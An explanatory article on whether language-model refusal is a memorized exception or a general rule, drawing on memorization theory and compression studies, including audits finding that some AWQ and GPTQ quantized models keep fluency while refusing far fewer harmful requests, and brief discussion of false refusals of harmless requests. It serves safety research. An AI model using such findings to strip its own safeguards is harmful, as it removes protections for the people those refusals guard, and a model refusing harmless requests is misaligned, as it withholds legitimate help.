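# Are refusal and other safety behaviors memorized exceptions or general rules?

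## What would it mean for refusal to be a memorized exception?

A large language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words before it. Developers set its internal numbers, called weights, in stages that differ enormously in size. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the network predicts the next word well across a huge body of text. Meta pretrained Llama 2, a model family it released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), as Touvron, Martin and colleagues report in *LLAMA 2* (2023). A pretrained model will finish "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but if asked a question, it may produce more questions, since lists of questions are common on the web.

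Fine-tuning turns such a model into an assistant, and the part that teaches the model to behave safely is called safety training. One method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which people write example prompts and the answers they want. One Llama 2 example asks for a poem to help remember the first ten chemical elements, and the annotator wrote the poem. Another asks for a brutal roast with swearing. The annotator answered that one with a refusal, which is a response that declines to do what a request asks, and suggested constructive feedback instead. Meta stopped after 27,540 SFT examples of all kinds.

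The other method is preference training, in which people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a second network to predict those choices, then train the language model to give answers that the second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the comparisons, without a second network. An early version of Llama 2's chat model wrote a scam email requesting $10,000 when asked to, but after RLHF with safety data, the model declined the same request.

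Developers also shrink finished models to make them cheaper to run. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and the fraction set to zero is called the sparsity. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) describes the usual methods as removing the weights that are closest to zero or that contribute least to the model's average success at predicting text. Quantization keeps all the weights but rounds each one so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 reduces the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16.

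Compressing a language model damages some abilities sooner than others. In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) pruned models of up to 33 billion parameters. Recall of facts, such as who wrote a novel, suffered once more than about 30% of the weights were gone, while the ability to learn a pattern from examples in the prompt held up until 60% or more were gone. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), removing redundant attention heads (components that move information between words) reduced the number of training passages that models could recite word for word, with little harm to their general command of language. If a model stores refusal the way it stores facts, it should lose refusal early when compressed.

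### Rules, exceptions and the long tail

English past tenses are the standard illustration of a rule with exceptions. *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses them to introduce the contrast for neural networks. "Kiss" becomes "kissed" and "kick" becomes "kicked", and a speaker who meets the invented verb "bink" will say "binked". But speakers can't derive "went" from "go", so they have to store it, like an entry in a look-up table. Small families such as sing–sang and ring–rang fall in between. The 1958 "wug test", which *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (Kirov and Cotterell, 2018) discusses, is the classic demonstration that people do more than store forms, because children and adults readily produce "wugged", a word they cannot have heard.

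A rule is a pattern that covers cases the learner never met. Memorization, informally, is storing the case itself. *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023), a survey of the subject, warns that there is no clear line between the two. A more usable definition is that a model has memorized a training example to the degree that it gets that example right only because the example was in the training data. Someone who has learned the "-ed" rule would get "kissed" right without ever having met it, but would need to have met "went" to get it right.

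Memorization matters most in the long tail, the many kinds of examples that are each rare but together make up a sizeable share of the data. A large collection of chair photographs, for instance, contains mostly ordinary chairs, but also a rocking chair, an iron throne and many other unusual ones. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) points out that large datasets also inevitably contain outliers and mislabeled items, and that a network can fit these only by memorizing them.

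A single network can learn a general rule and also memorize exceptions to it. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyzes a learner that receives most of its labels from a hidden rule and the remaining fraction, ε, at random. Nothing marks which labels are random, and those labels can only be memorized. With enough spare capacity, the learner can recall them and still apply the rule to new inputs. There is a tradeoff, because stronger regularization (a penalty that keeps the weights small) can improve the learner's grasp of the rule while degrading recall. A model could therefore have a general habit of refusing as well as memorized special cases.

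Rule-like behavior can also come from stored cases. In *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024) gave the language model GPT-J invented adjectives and checked whether it preferred "-ity" or "-ness" to make the noun. They compared its choices with those of a rule-based model and of a model that copies the most similar stored words. For regular endings such as "-ish", both agreed with GPT-J on 99.7% of the words. They differed only on variable endings such as "-ous", where the best similarity model agreed with GPT-J on 70% of the words and the best rule-based model on 66%. The margin is small, but the method is relevant to refusal because a model that declines an unseen request may be applying a rule, or the request may just be similar to something in its training data.

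### Three accounts of refusal

On the exception account, the model has memorized many separate cases in which to refuse. On the surface-rule account, it follows a general rule based on the request's wording or topic. On the concept account, it follows a general rule based on whether the request is harmful.

Suppose that safety training included the request for a scam email, and consider two new requests. One asks for a message in which the writer pretends to be stranded abroad so that strangers will wire money, but doesn't use the word "scam". The other asks for a quiz that teaches grandparents to spot scam emails. A model that has only memorized cases refuses the original request and helps with both new ones. A model with a surface rule about the word "scam" writes the fraudulent message and refuses the quiz. Refusing a harmless request, such as the quiz, is called a false refusal. A model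 that judges requests by whether they are harmful refuses to write the message and writes the quiz.

The surface rule is a realistic possibility. Touvron and colleagues found that Llama 2's chat model struggled with safe prompts that contained words like "bomb", and *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) describes safety-tuned models as prone to relying on shallow cues instead of real differences in meaning.

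The accounts imply different results on five tests. In the third row, "influence" means how much removing or reweighting a given training example would change a model's behavior on one input.

| Test | Exception account | Surface-rule account | Concept account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Refusals drop out early and unevenly, rare cases first | Refusals that share a cue weaken together, about when other broad patterns do | Refusal weakens as a whole, about when the model's grasp of harm does |
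| Data frequency | Each kind of harm needs its own examples | The frequency of the cue matters, whatever the harm | Beyond a modest number of examples, the count for one kind of harm matters little |
| Influence | A refusal depends on one or a few examples | It depends a little on many examples with similar wording or topic | It depends a little on many examples that share harmfulness but not wording |
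| Reworded or unseen requests | The model complies, unless a stored case is very close | It refuses only if the cue is present | It refuses |
| Harmless look-alikes | The model helps, unless a stored case is very close | It refuses | It helps |

None of these tests settles the matter alone. The "unless" in the exception column matters because a model that has memorized exceptions can also refuse prompts that resemble them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains the spread of refusal during safety training in roughly this way, saying that training on some harmful prompts raises refusal on others because the prompts are similar. In the same experiments, a small model also became more inclined to refuse ordinary prompts. Refusal of prompts reworded only slightly from the training data is therefore weak evidence against the exception account, and refusal of very different kinds of harm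 is much better evidence.

Compression has a different weakness as a test. Standard pruning removes the weights that matter least for predicting average text, whether or not they store memorized material. Harmful requests make up a tiny share of that text, so pruning could remove even a fully general refusal rule early. The order in which refusals disappear is therefore better evidence than early loss alone. If the model stops refusing rare kinds of harmful requests before common ones, that favors the exception account.

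Influence estimates can also mislead in the opposite direction. Removing one example changes little when near copies of it remain, so a refusal memorized from a thousand almost identical examples would seem not to depend on any of them. Refusals do tend to be alike. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) collected answers to 1,000 harmful prompts and found that half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers began with "I cannot provide information".

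### Two places where refusal could be a tail

Refusal may be rare among all the behaviors a model learns. Separately, some harms may be rare among the requests it learns to refuse.

How rare refusal is overall depends on whether one compares it with pretraining or fine-tuning data. Llama 2's safety data are tiny compared with its 2 trillion tokens of pretraining text, but they are a substantial part of fine-tuning. In one experiment, Touvron and colleagues used about 0.1 million safety samples and 0.9 million helpfulness samples, so safety made up a tenth of the mix. Zhang and colleagues mean this overall rarity when they call refusal an "outlier mode", a narrow kind of response set apart from everything else the model writes.

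Refusal has a long tail of rare cases because the prompts that call for it vary so much. Meta's annotators wrote prompts on theft, terrorism, defamation, eating disorders, medical advice and other topics, and combined those topics with styles of attack such as misspelling, metaphor, role play and languages other than English. Many of the combinations must have had few examples. Touvron and colleagues are referring to these very specific cases when they call safety "inherently a long-tail problem".

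Evidence about refusal as a whole does not transfer to refusals of particular harms, or the reverse. If pruning left a model able to write good poems but willing to help with harmful requests of every kind, that would suggest that refusal as a whole is fragile, but it would not show that the model had stored its refusal of fossil smuggling separately from its refusal of shoplifting. If a model reliably refused to help with shoplifting but only occasionally refused to help with fossil smuggling, the rarer harm would be poorly covered, but refusal overall might still survive compression as well as grammar does.

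### Rare, memorized, lost first, unable to generalize

Discussions of refusal often treat four claims as one: that it is rare in the data, that models memorize it, that they lose it first, and that it fails to generalize. These claims are easy to confuse because all four hold in the best-known examples, such as uncommon irregular verbs. Their irregular forms are rare, speakers have to memorize them, they tend to disappear early, and they are mostly no help with new verbs. *Quantifying the evolutionary dynamics of language* (Lieberman, Michel and colleagues, 2007) followed 177 irregular Old English verbs into the present and found that a verb used a hundred times less often became regular ten times as fast. Of the 12 verbs in the rarest group, only "slink" is still irregular; the others, including "delve", now take "-ed".

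A rare behavior is not necessarily memorized or easily lost. When "google" was new as a verb, its past tense was very rare, but nobody had to memorize "googled", and people are unlikely to forget it as long as they know the "-ed" rule. Similarly, a safety dataset might contain only one request about forged concert tickets, but the model might have learned to refuse such requests from other examples of fraud, even without that one.

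Memorized forms can be common and durable. Fewer than 3% of modern English verbs are irregular, but the ten most common all are, and none of the 13 most frequent verbs in Lieberman's list has become regular in some 1,200 years. In *Internal and External Dynamics in Language*, Cuskley, Pugliese and colleagues (2014) found that irregular forms made up 65–70% of past-tense uses in American English between 1830 and 1989. That share counts every occurrence of a verb, so the most frequent verbs, which are mostly irregular, dominate it. A form as common as "went" counts as memorized only if all its occurrences are treated as a single training example, because removing one occurrence would change almost nothing. Even rare memorized forms sometimes survive. Lieberman and colleagues thought "wed" was likely to be the next verb to become regular, but in the American data "wed" had replaced "wedded".

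Memorized exceptions can still generalize to similar cases. Cuskley and colleagues argue that verbs can become irregular by analogy with irregular verbs that sound similar, as when "lit" replaced "lighted" on the model of "hide" and "hid". Similarly, Usynin and colleagues describe how memorizing an unusual training example can help a machine learning model with similar unusual cases later.

Arithmetic in language models seems to be a case of early loss without memorization. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) split a model's weight matrices into components and removed those to which its average prediction error was least sensitive. The model then recited far less training text. It also got worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, while logical reasoning and answering from a supplied passage held up. They suggest that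 arithmetic relies on narrow, specialized directions in the weights, whether or not the model had memorized the particular sums. Refusal could likewise be a general rule that relies on narrow directions in the weights.

A general rule learned from plenty of data can also fail on new cases. Children who have learned to add "-ed" for the past tense say "goed". *Refuse without Refusal* notes that language models can rely on word overlap or negation when judging whether one sentence follows from another. They then make mistakes when those cues don't match the meaning. A refusal rule based on surface cues would fail in the same way, even if the model had memorized nothing.

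Refusal can generalize to new prompts and still be easy to lose. Zhang and colleagues trained a model to answer harmful prompts with one fixed refusal, mixing in harmless prompts. Within about 100 training steps, it gave that refusal almost perfectly on both the training prompts and harmful prompts held out from training. Yet further training on harmless data easily overwrote such fixed refusals. The generalization also doesn't establish that the model had learned a concept of harm. When a fixed, unrelated sentence replaced the refusal in training, the model extended it to the held-out prompts just as quickly, and a model could have recognized those prompts by their wording and topic instead of their harmfulness.

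## Why do neural networks memorize rare cases, and are those lost first under compression?

Neural networks typically get 95–100% of their training examples right, even on tasks where they get only 50–80% of new examples right. They can even learn over 90% of the labels in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, when researchers assign those labels at random. Machine learning courses have usually taught that memorization is the opposite of generalization, and that training should leave odd or mislabeled examples wrong because fitting them makes a model more complex without helping it on new data. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Vitaly Feldman explains why memorization might be useful. If the data have a long tail of rare examples, a learner that doesn't memorize them will make more mistakes on new data.

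### Why memorizing rare cases can pay

Feldman treats every class as a mixture of subpopulations, a few of them common and many of them rare. Photographs labeled "bird", for example, show many species, in flight, in close-up or half hidden by leaves. The learning algorithm isn't given the frequency of each subpopulation, and it can't reliably label examples from a subpopulation until it has trained on at least one of them.

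In a dataset of n examples, some subpopulations will appear many times, some never, and some exactly once. Whether it helps to memorize a one-off example depends on how common its subpopulation really is. If the subpopulation makes up about 1/n of all data, more examples of it will probably turn up later, and a learner that has memorized the first will get them right. If it is far rarer, another example may never appear.

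A learner can't tell from a single example whether it comes from a more common subpopulation or a very rare one. Suppose, following one of Feldman's illustrations, that a dataset has 10,000 examples. Half of all data come from 5,000 subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 10,000, and the other half from 50 million subpopulations, each with a frequency of 1 in 100 million. The dataset will then contain about 1,840 one-off examples from the more common subpopulations and about 5,000 from the very rare ones. If the learner memorizes none of them, it will do badly on subpopulations that make up about 18% of future data. Memorizing all 6,840 avoids that loss but means storing about 5,000 examples that will almost never be useful.

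The general result puts a price on each one-off example that the learner gets wrong. That price is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and E is the average over subpopulations. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of seeing a subpopulation once in n draws, and the extra α in the numerator turns the fraction into an average frequency. A learner's error is at least the lowest achievable error plus τ₁ times the number of one-off examples it gets wrong. In the illustration above, τ₁ is about 0.27/n, because roughly 27% of the one-off examples come from subpopulations with frequency 1/n.

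Feldman also works through an example with a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subpopulation is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, about 17% of the examples are one-offs. If there are ten classes and the learner can only guess on those examples, its error is about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable error of about 15%.

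The same reasoning applies to some mislabeled examples. If a mislabeled photograph is the only one of its kind, its label is still the learner's best guess, so memorizing it makes sense. But if the dataset contains many similar photographs with the right label, the learner can learn the correct label from those, and memorizing the wrong one may do harm.

The theory applies only when the learner couldn't have predicted an example's label from the rest of the data. Feldman assumes this is true of a large share of subpopulations, but it may not be true of refusal. If a model can infer from other fraud requests that it should refuse to help forge concert tickets, the theory implies that it doesn't need to memorize that case. The theory also assumes that memorizing an example changes the learner's answers on the rest of its subpopulation. A memorized refusal, for example, can extend to very similar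 requests.

### Measuring memorization

Feldman defines an example's memorization score as the probability that a network labels it correctly if trained on it, minus the probability if trained without it. Both probabilities are over training runs with different random starting weights.

Suppose researchers train 100 networks on data that include a photograph of a rocking chair, and 95 of them label it "chair". They train another 100 without that photograph, and only 20 label it "chair". The score is the difference, 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75. An ordinary dining chair might score 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01, because networks can learn to recognize it from the other chairs. A table mislabeled "chair" might score 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88, so a high score can indicate either a useful rare example or a labeling mistake. The average score over a dataset is essentially the gap between accuracy on training data and accuracy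 on new data. A network that gets every training example right but only 75% of new ones has an average score of about 0.25.

*Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that Feldman's score in effect measures generalization, because it depends on whether a network could label the example from the rest of the data. The paper instead measures how accurately a network predicts random labels attached to its training images, and finds no correlation between the two measures. The objection is fair if the question is how much a network has stored about an example. For refusal, though, the question is whether a model would have declined a request without having trained on it, which is what Feldman's score measures.

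Memorization also affects how networks treat new inputs. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained networks on the same random labels from different starting weights. The networks made different predictions on unseen images, unlike networks that had learned to generalize. If models had only memorized their refusals, separately trained copies might likewise disagree about unfamiliar requests.

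Computing Feldman's score directly would take millions of training runs for a dataset of 50,000 examples. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, instead estimated it by training 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training images. Each image was therefore missing from the training data of about 600 networks, which they could compare with the other 1,400. About 32% of the images had a score of 0.3 or more. The high-scoring images they examined were a mixture of unusual, ambiguous and mislabeled ones.

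Removing that 32% from the training data lowered accuracy on new images by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of images at random lowered it by about 2.6 points. The memorized images therefore helped accuracy more than average, but most of the loss would have come from removing that many images of any kind.

Feldman and Zhang found stronger support in pairs of images. In each pair, a memorized training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet contained 1,641 such pairs, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9% of the test set. Of those test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on just one training image.

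They then ran a removal experiment on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where they had found 1,015 pairs. Without the training images from those pairs, accuracy on the partner test images fell from 72% to 45%. Overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 73.5%, and the partner images accounted for nearly all of that drop. The memorized images therefore helped with their partner images and little else, as the theory predicts. Near-duplicates explain some of the effect, since the pairs with the strongest influence were almost always copies or photographs from the same series. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and most of those were images that looked alike but came from different series.

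Feldman and Zhang also tried a shortcut that retrained only a network's last layer on each subset of CIFAR-100. Full retraining had found 18,099 training images with memorization scores above 0.25, while the shortcut found 38. Most of the memorization must therefore have happened in the earlier layers, so it isn't stored separately at the end of the network, where compression could spare or delete it.

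### What compression does to image networks

Feldman expects compression to hurt rare cases most because it limits how much a network can memorize. Suppose compression caps the memorization score at 0.5. With 5,000 subpopulations in a Zipf distribution, the cap lowers accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points when there are 50,000 examples and by about 3.5 points when there are only 10,000. A group with a fifth as much data would therefore lose more than twice as much accuracy. However, the cap is an assumption, and Feldman calls this way of thinking about compression somewhat simplistic. The calculation doesn't show that setting weights to zero removes memorized examples first.

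Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) tested what real compression does in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* They trained 30 networks for each setting and compared the groups, because any two networks will disagree about some images by chance. They pruned some groups to between 30% and 90% sparsity by gradually removing the smallest weights during training, and quantized others after training.

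They call an image a pruning-identified exemplar (PIE) if the most common prediction among the pruned networks differs from that among the unpruned ones, regardless of the image's true label. They also tested whether each class's accuracy changed by significantly more or less than overall accuracy. The table gives their results on ImageNet, using 50,000 test images.

| Compression | Accuracy | Classes disproportionately affected (of 1,000) | PIEs | Unpruned networks' accuracy on the PIEs |
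|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.68% | – | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 | 26.21% |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 | 28.74% |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 | 32.06% |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 | 39.81% |
| 16-bit quantization | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 | – |
| 8-bit quantization (fixed-point) | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 | – |

At 90% sparsity, accuracy had fallen by only about 4 percentage points, but pruning had disproportionately affected 637 classes, and 10.27% of the test images were PIEs. Some of the 637 classes did better than average after pruning, but the typical loss was much larger than the typical gain. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression impairs a network's accuracy on the long tail of infrequent cases. Their data show that average accuracy hides uneven damage, but it is less clear whether the PIEs are the long tail.

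Many PIEs appear even when compression barely changes the networks. Quantization to 16 bits lowered accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points, but it produced more PIEs than removing 30% of the weights did. This is probably because networks are almost evenly split on some images, so a new group of 30 networks may favor a different label. Comparing two groups of uncompressed networks would show how often that happens. If it happens for about 2,000 images, pruning to 90% sparsity accounts for roughly 3,000 of the 5,136 PIEs.

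The class results have a similar baseline. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would make about 50 of 1,000 classes seem affected. That is close to the 58 under 16-bit quantization, but chance can't explain 637 affected classes.

Unpruned networks also got most PIEs wrong. They correctly classified about 26% of the PIEs found at 30% sparsity and about 40% of those found at 90%, compared with 76.75% of all test images. So for most PIEs, pruning can't have turned a typical network's correct answer into a wrong one. But the correct label was among the unpruned networks' top five guesses for 78.9% of the PIEs found at 90% sparsity.

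Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to describe 1,230 images without telling them which were PIEs, and the answers help explain why PIEs are hard. Of the PIEs, 59% showed several objects, compared with 40% of the other images. About 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction, such as telling a rock crab from a fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the others. The label was wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the others.

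A network that switches between "canoe" and "paddle" on an image showing both hasn't forgotten anything. Cartoons, paintings and other abstract depictions are closer to what "rare" usually means, and they made up only 5.8% of the PIEs, compared with 3.4% of the other images. Some PIEs probably belong to the long tail, but the volunteers' answers mostly point to ambiguity and bad labels, and they don't show how many similar images were in the training data.

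Pruning also did damage that has little to do with forgetting particular examples. At 90% sparsity, accuracy fell from 42.2% to 25.3% on images with impulse noise (random speckling), but only from 69.5% to 64.1% on images with altered brightness. Hooker and colleagues had trained the networks on uncorrupted images, so there were no speckled examples to forget. Pruning must have weakened the networks' ability to apply what they had learned under unfamiliar conditions. A compressed language model that stops refusing oddly worded requests could likewise have become worse at applying a general rule.

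### When rarity is measured directly

Medical images allow a more direct test, because some diseases are much rarer than others in the training data. In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability*, Khalid, Saleem and colleagues (2026) pruned networks that detect conditions in chest X-rays and in photographs of skin lesions. They used two kinds of network and four pruning methods, at up to 95% sparsity. The X-ray training data contained 44,625 images with no finding but only 88 of pneumomediastinum (air in the space between the lungs).

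Pruning generally reduced performance on rarer conditions earlier and by more. Khalid and colleagues recorded the sparsity at which each condition first lost 20% of its average precision, a measure of how well a network ranks images with the condition above images without it. Common conditions usually tolerated more pruning before reaching that point, though some did not fit this pattern.

The correlation appeared with all four methods, including one that removed weights at random. This matters for refusal because standard pruning might remove rarely used weights by design. Random pruning doesn't target those weights, but it still hurt performance more on rare conditions than on common ones.

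Khalid and colleagues hypothesize that networks develop many redundant ways of recognizing a common disease and only a few for a rare one, so the same amount of pruning is more likely to destroy the network's ability to recognize the rare one. This explanation doesn't require memorization, since a network could learn a general pattern from 88 images and still have few redundant ways of recognizing it.

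"Forgetting" is also a loose term for some of these results. Two of the pruning methods chose which weights to remove before the networks had trained on any medical images, so those networks never learned the rare conditions as well as unpruned networks did. The measurements for the rarest conditions are also noisy, because one had only 55 test images. The study supports the claim that rare categories are more vulnerable to pruning, but it doesn't show how the networks had stored them.

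### Facts, recitation and reasoning in language models

Feldman and Zhang worked only with images. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) notes that research on language had usually treated memorization as a hindrance to generalization. Language models also do many things that an image classifier doesn't, such as reciting passages, recalling facts and reasoning from a prompt, and these tasks may depend on memorization to different degrees.

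*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) found that memorization was stronger and lasted longer in the larger models of Pythia, a family of language models that differ in size. It estimated memorization with a method adapted from econometrics. Compressed models and small models trained from scratch both have less room to store information, though they aren't the same.

In 2023, Jin and colleagues found that pruning makes language models lose facts before they lose the ability to learn from examples in the prompt. They varied how much of the answer the prompt contained, and measured what share of the weights they could prune before accuracy fell by more than 5% of its original value. For trivia questions without a supporting passage, the limit was 30% on one dataset and 40% on another. When the prompt included a passage with the answer, the limit rose to 50% or 60%. When the passage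 contradicted the real fact and the model had to follow the passage, the limit was 70%. Smaller models trained separately showed the same contrast, so it isn't specific to pruning.

These experiments compare information in the weights with information in the prompt, not rare knowledge with common knowledge or memorized cases with general rules. A model's tendency to refuse and its grammar must both come largely from its weights, so the early loss of facts doesn't show that refusal would also be lost early.

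Recitation of training text is even more fragile than factual recall, but its loss is easy to misinterpret. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* reports removing 729 of the 1,200 attention heads from GPT-2-XL, an older language model. Before the removal, the model could continue 5,540 training passages word for word from their first 32 tokens; afterward, it could continue 473. Its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, improved from 10.08 to 9.16 on the benchmark used to choose the heads. Removing the same number of heads at random cut recitation further, to an average of 330 passages, but raised perplexity to 146.82.

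A badly damaged model can't recite memorized text because it can barely predict text at all. Any claim that compression removes one ability first therefore needs a comparison with the model's general abilities at the same level of compression. Exact recitation is also a strict test, since a model with a 2% chance of error at each token would complete only about half of all 32-token passages perfectly.

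Some memorized text does survive in smaller models. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) examines distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". In one experiment, the student had memorized 706 training examples. These tended to be repetitive and easy for the teacher to predict. Short stock refusals that hardly vary with the request are similarly predictable, so a smaller model might keep the words of a refusal even if it became worse at deciding when to use them.

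The loss-curvature study by Merullo and colleagues comes closest to separating memorization from general ability inside a language model. Loss is the model's prediction error, and its curvature in a given direction is how sharply the error changes as the weights move in that direction. A single memorized passage typically has high curvature in some directions, because a small change to the weights can spoil exact recall. But these directions differ from passage to passage, so they look almost flat when averaged over many texts, while directions that many texts use keep a moderate curvature.

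Merullo and colleagues estimated this average over about 20 million tokens for OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters (another word for its weights). They then removed the flattest directions from parts of three layers. The edited model kept the following shares of its original performance:

| Task | Share of original performance |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied passage | 93–99% |
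| Recalling facts | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic-heavy math | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one arithmetic problem about three flocks of sheep, the edited model set out every step correctly but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. This error fits the suggestion by Merullo and colleagues that arithmetic relies on narrow directions in the weights, as recitation and factual recall seem to.

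Merullo and colleagues used known memorized passages to choose which layers to edit, so their method was less neutral than ordinary compression, and the collapse of recitation was partly by design. The losses in arithmetic and factual recall are more informative because the researchers didn't choose the layers to cause them.

They also trained an image network with random labels on 10% of its training images, and it learned to repeat the random label for 81.6% of those images. After they removed flat directions from two layers, it repeated the random label for 3.5% and gave the true label for 66.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network had learned the general rule alongside the exceptions, and applied it once most of the exceptions were gone. If refusals were memorized exceptions to a general habit of helping, removing them should likewise leave a model that helps.

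Within factual recall, Merullo and colleagues found that accuracy fell more for rarer kinds of facts. It changed little for common relations, such as a country's largest city or a band's lead singer, but fell by 78% for a company's chief executive, one of the rarest relations. This resembles the pattern in the medical images, but the frequency ranking is approximate because it comes from an earlier model with different training data. Companies also change chief executives, so the training text probably contains conflicting answers, which may have contributed to the drop.

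## Do language models lose refusal before other abilities when they are compressed?

Some compressed language models write about as well as before but refuse far fewer harmful requests. Others hardly change, and some refuse more. If refusal is a memorized exception, models should lose it before other abilities, but they could also lose a general refusal rule early. So we also need to know which compression methods cause the losses and what else the models lose along with refusal.

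### Fluent models that stop refusing

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether developers can skip safety tests on a quantized model that still writes well. It covers 51 combinations of model and storage format, from six models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Most of the quantized versions use GGUF, a file format for running models on personal computers, at levels from a nominal eight bits per weight (Q8_0) down to two (Q2_K). The other 11 use AWQ or GPTQ, which both use four bits. AWQ protects the weights that matter most on a sample of text, while GPTQ adjusts the weights it has not yet rounded to make up for earlier rounding errors.

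Kadadekar tested every version on the same safety prompts, which included harmful requests and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). BERTScore, one of the three measures of text quality, compares the meaning of an answer with that of a reference answer. A version counted as a "hidden danger" if its quality fell by no more than 2 points while refusal fell by at least 10. Nine versions met that definition, and Mistral 7B at Q2_K narrowly missed it.

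| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
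| Mistral 7B | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |

Milder formats hardly affected refusal. Kadadekar, who used a language model as a judge, found that no model's refusal rate changed by more than 2.73 points at Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M or Q4_K_M. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, likewise found that Q4_K_M caused no shift in either of two 3-billion-parameter models.

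Fewer bits cannot fully explain the large losses. Q2_K uses fewer bits per weight than AWQ or GPTQ, but the largest change Kadadekar's judge recorded at Q2_K was 16 points, compared with 57 for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ. If models forgot refusals because they ran out of room to store them, Q2_K should have done the most damage. Software may explain part of the difference, because Kadadekar ran the GGUF files, which include Q2_K, with one program and the AWQ and GPTQ versions with others.

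The quality scores may also be a poor measure of the models' other abilities. Rounding the weights of Llama 3.2 1B to four bits raised its BERTScore by more than 8 points, but probably didn't make it a better writer. A change in the length or format of its answers could have brought them closer to the reference texts. The audit gives good reason not to infer refusal from such scores, but it is weaker evidence that the models' other abilities survived.

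### Do smaller models lose more?

If refusals are memorized exceptions, a smaller model should lose more of them at the same level of compression, because it has less spare room for memorized cases. Kadadekar's results partly fit this prediction. Averaged across AWQ and GPTQ, refusal fell by 65 points in Llama 3.2 1B, 22 points in Llama 3.2 3B and 14 points in Mistral 7B.

Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, doesn't fit the trend. It lost 55 points under GPTQ, more than twice as much as the similarly sized Llama 3.2 3B. Qwen2.5 7B is an exception in the other direction. It is about the same size as Mistral 7B, but neither its AWQ nor its GPTQ version was among the ten cases. Only the two Llama models come from the same family, so the rest of the trend could reflect differences in training.

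*The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the same 100 harmful prompts before and after compression. The table shows how many prompts each model refused before compression but answered afterward.

| Model | 4-bit quantization | Pruning to 20% sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 5 | 14 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 2 |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | 10 | 10 |
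| Qwen2.5 7B | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2 | 4 |

The larger Llama model again did better than the smaller one. But Gemma 2 2B lost fewer refusals than Mistral 7B, which is more than three times its size.

Comparing uncompressed models of different sizes avoids the side effects of any particular compression method. In *SAFECHAIN*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested the DeepSeek-R1 family, whose models write out long reasoning before they answer. The share of safe responses to 310 harmful requests rose from 19% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 70 billion and 85% at 671 billion.

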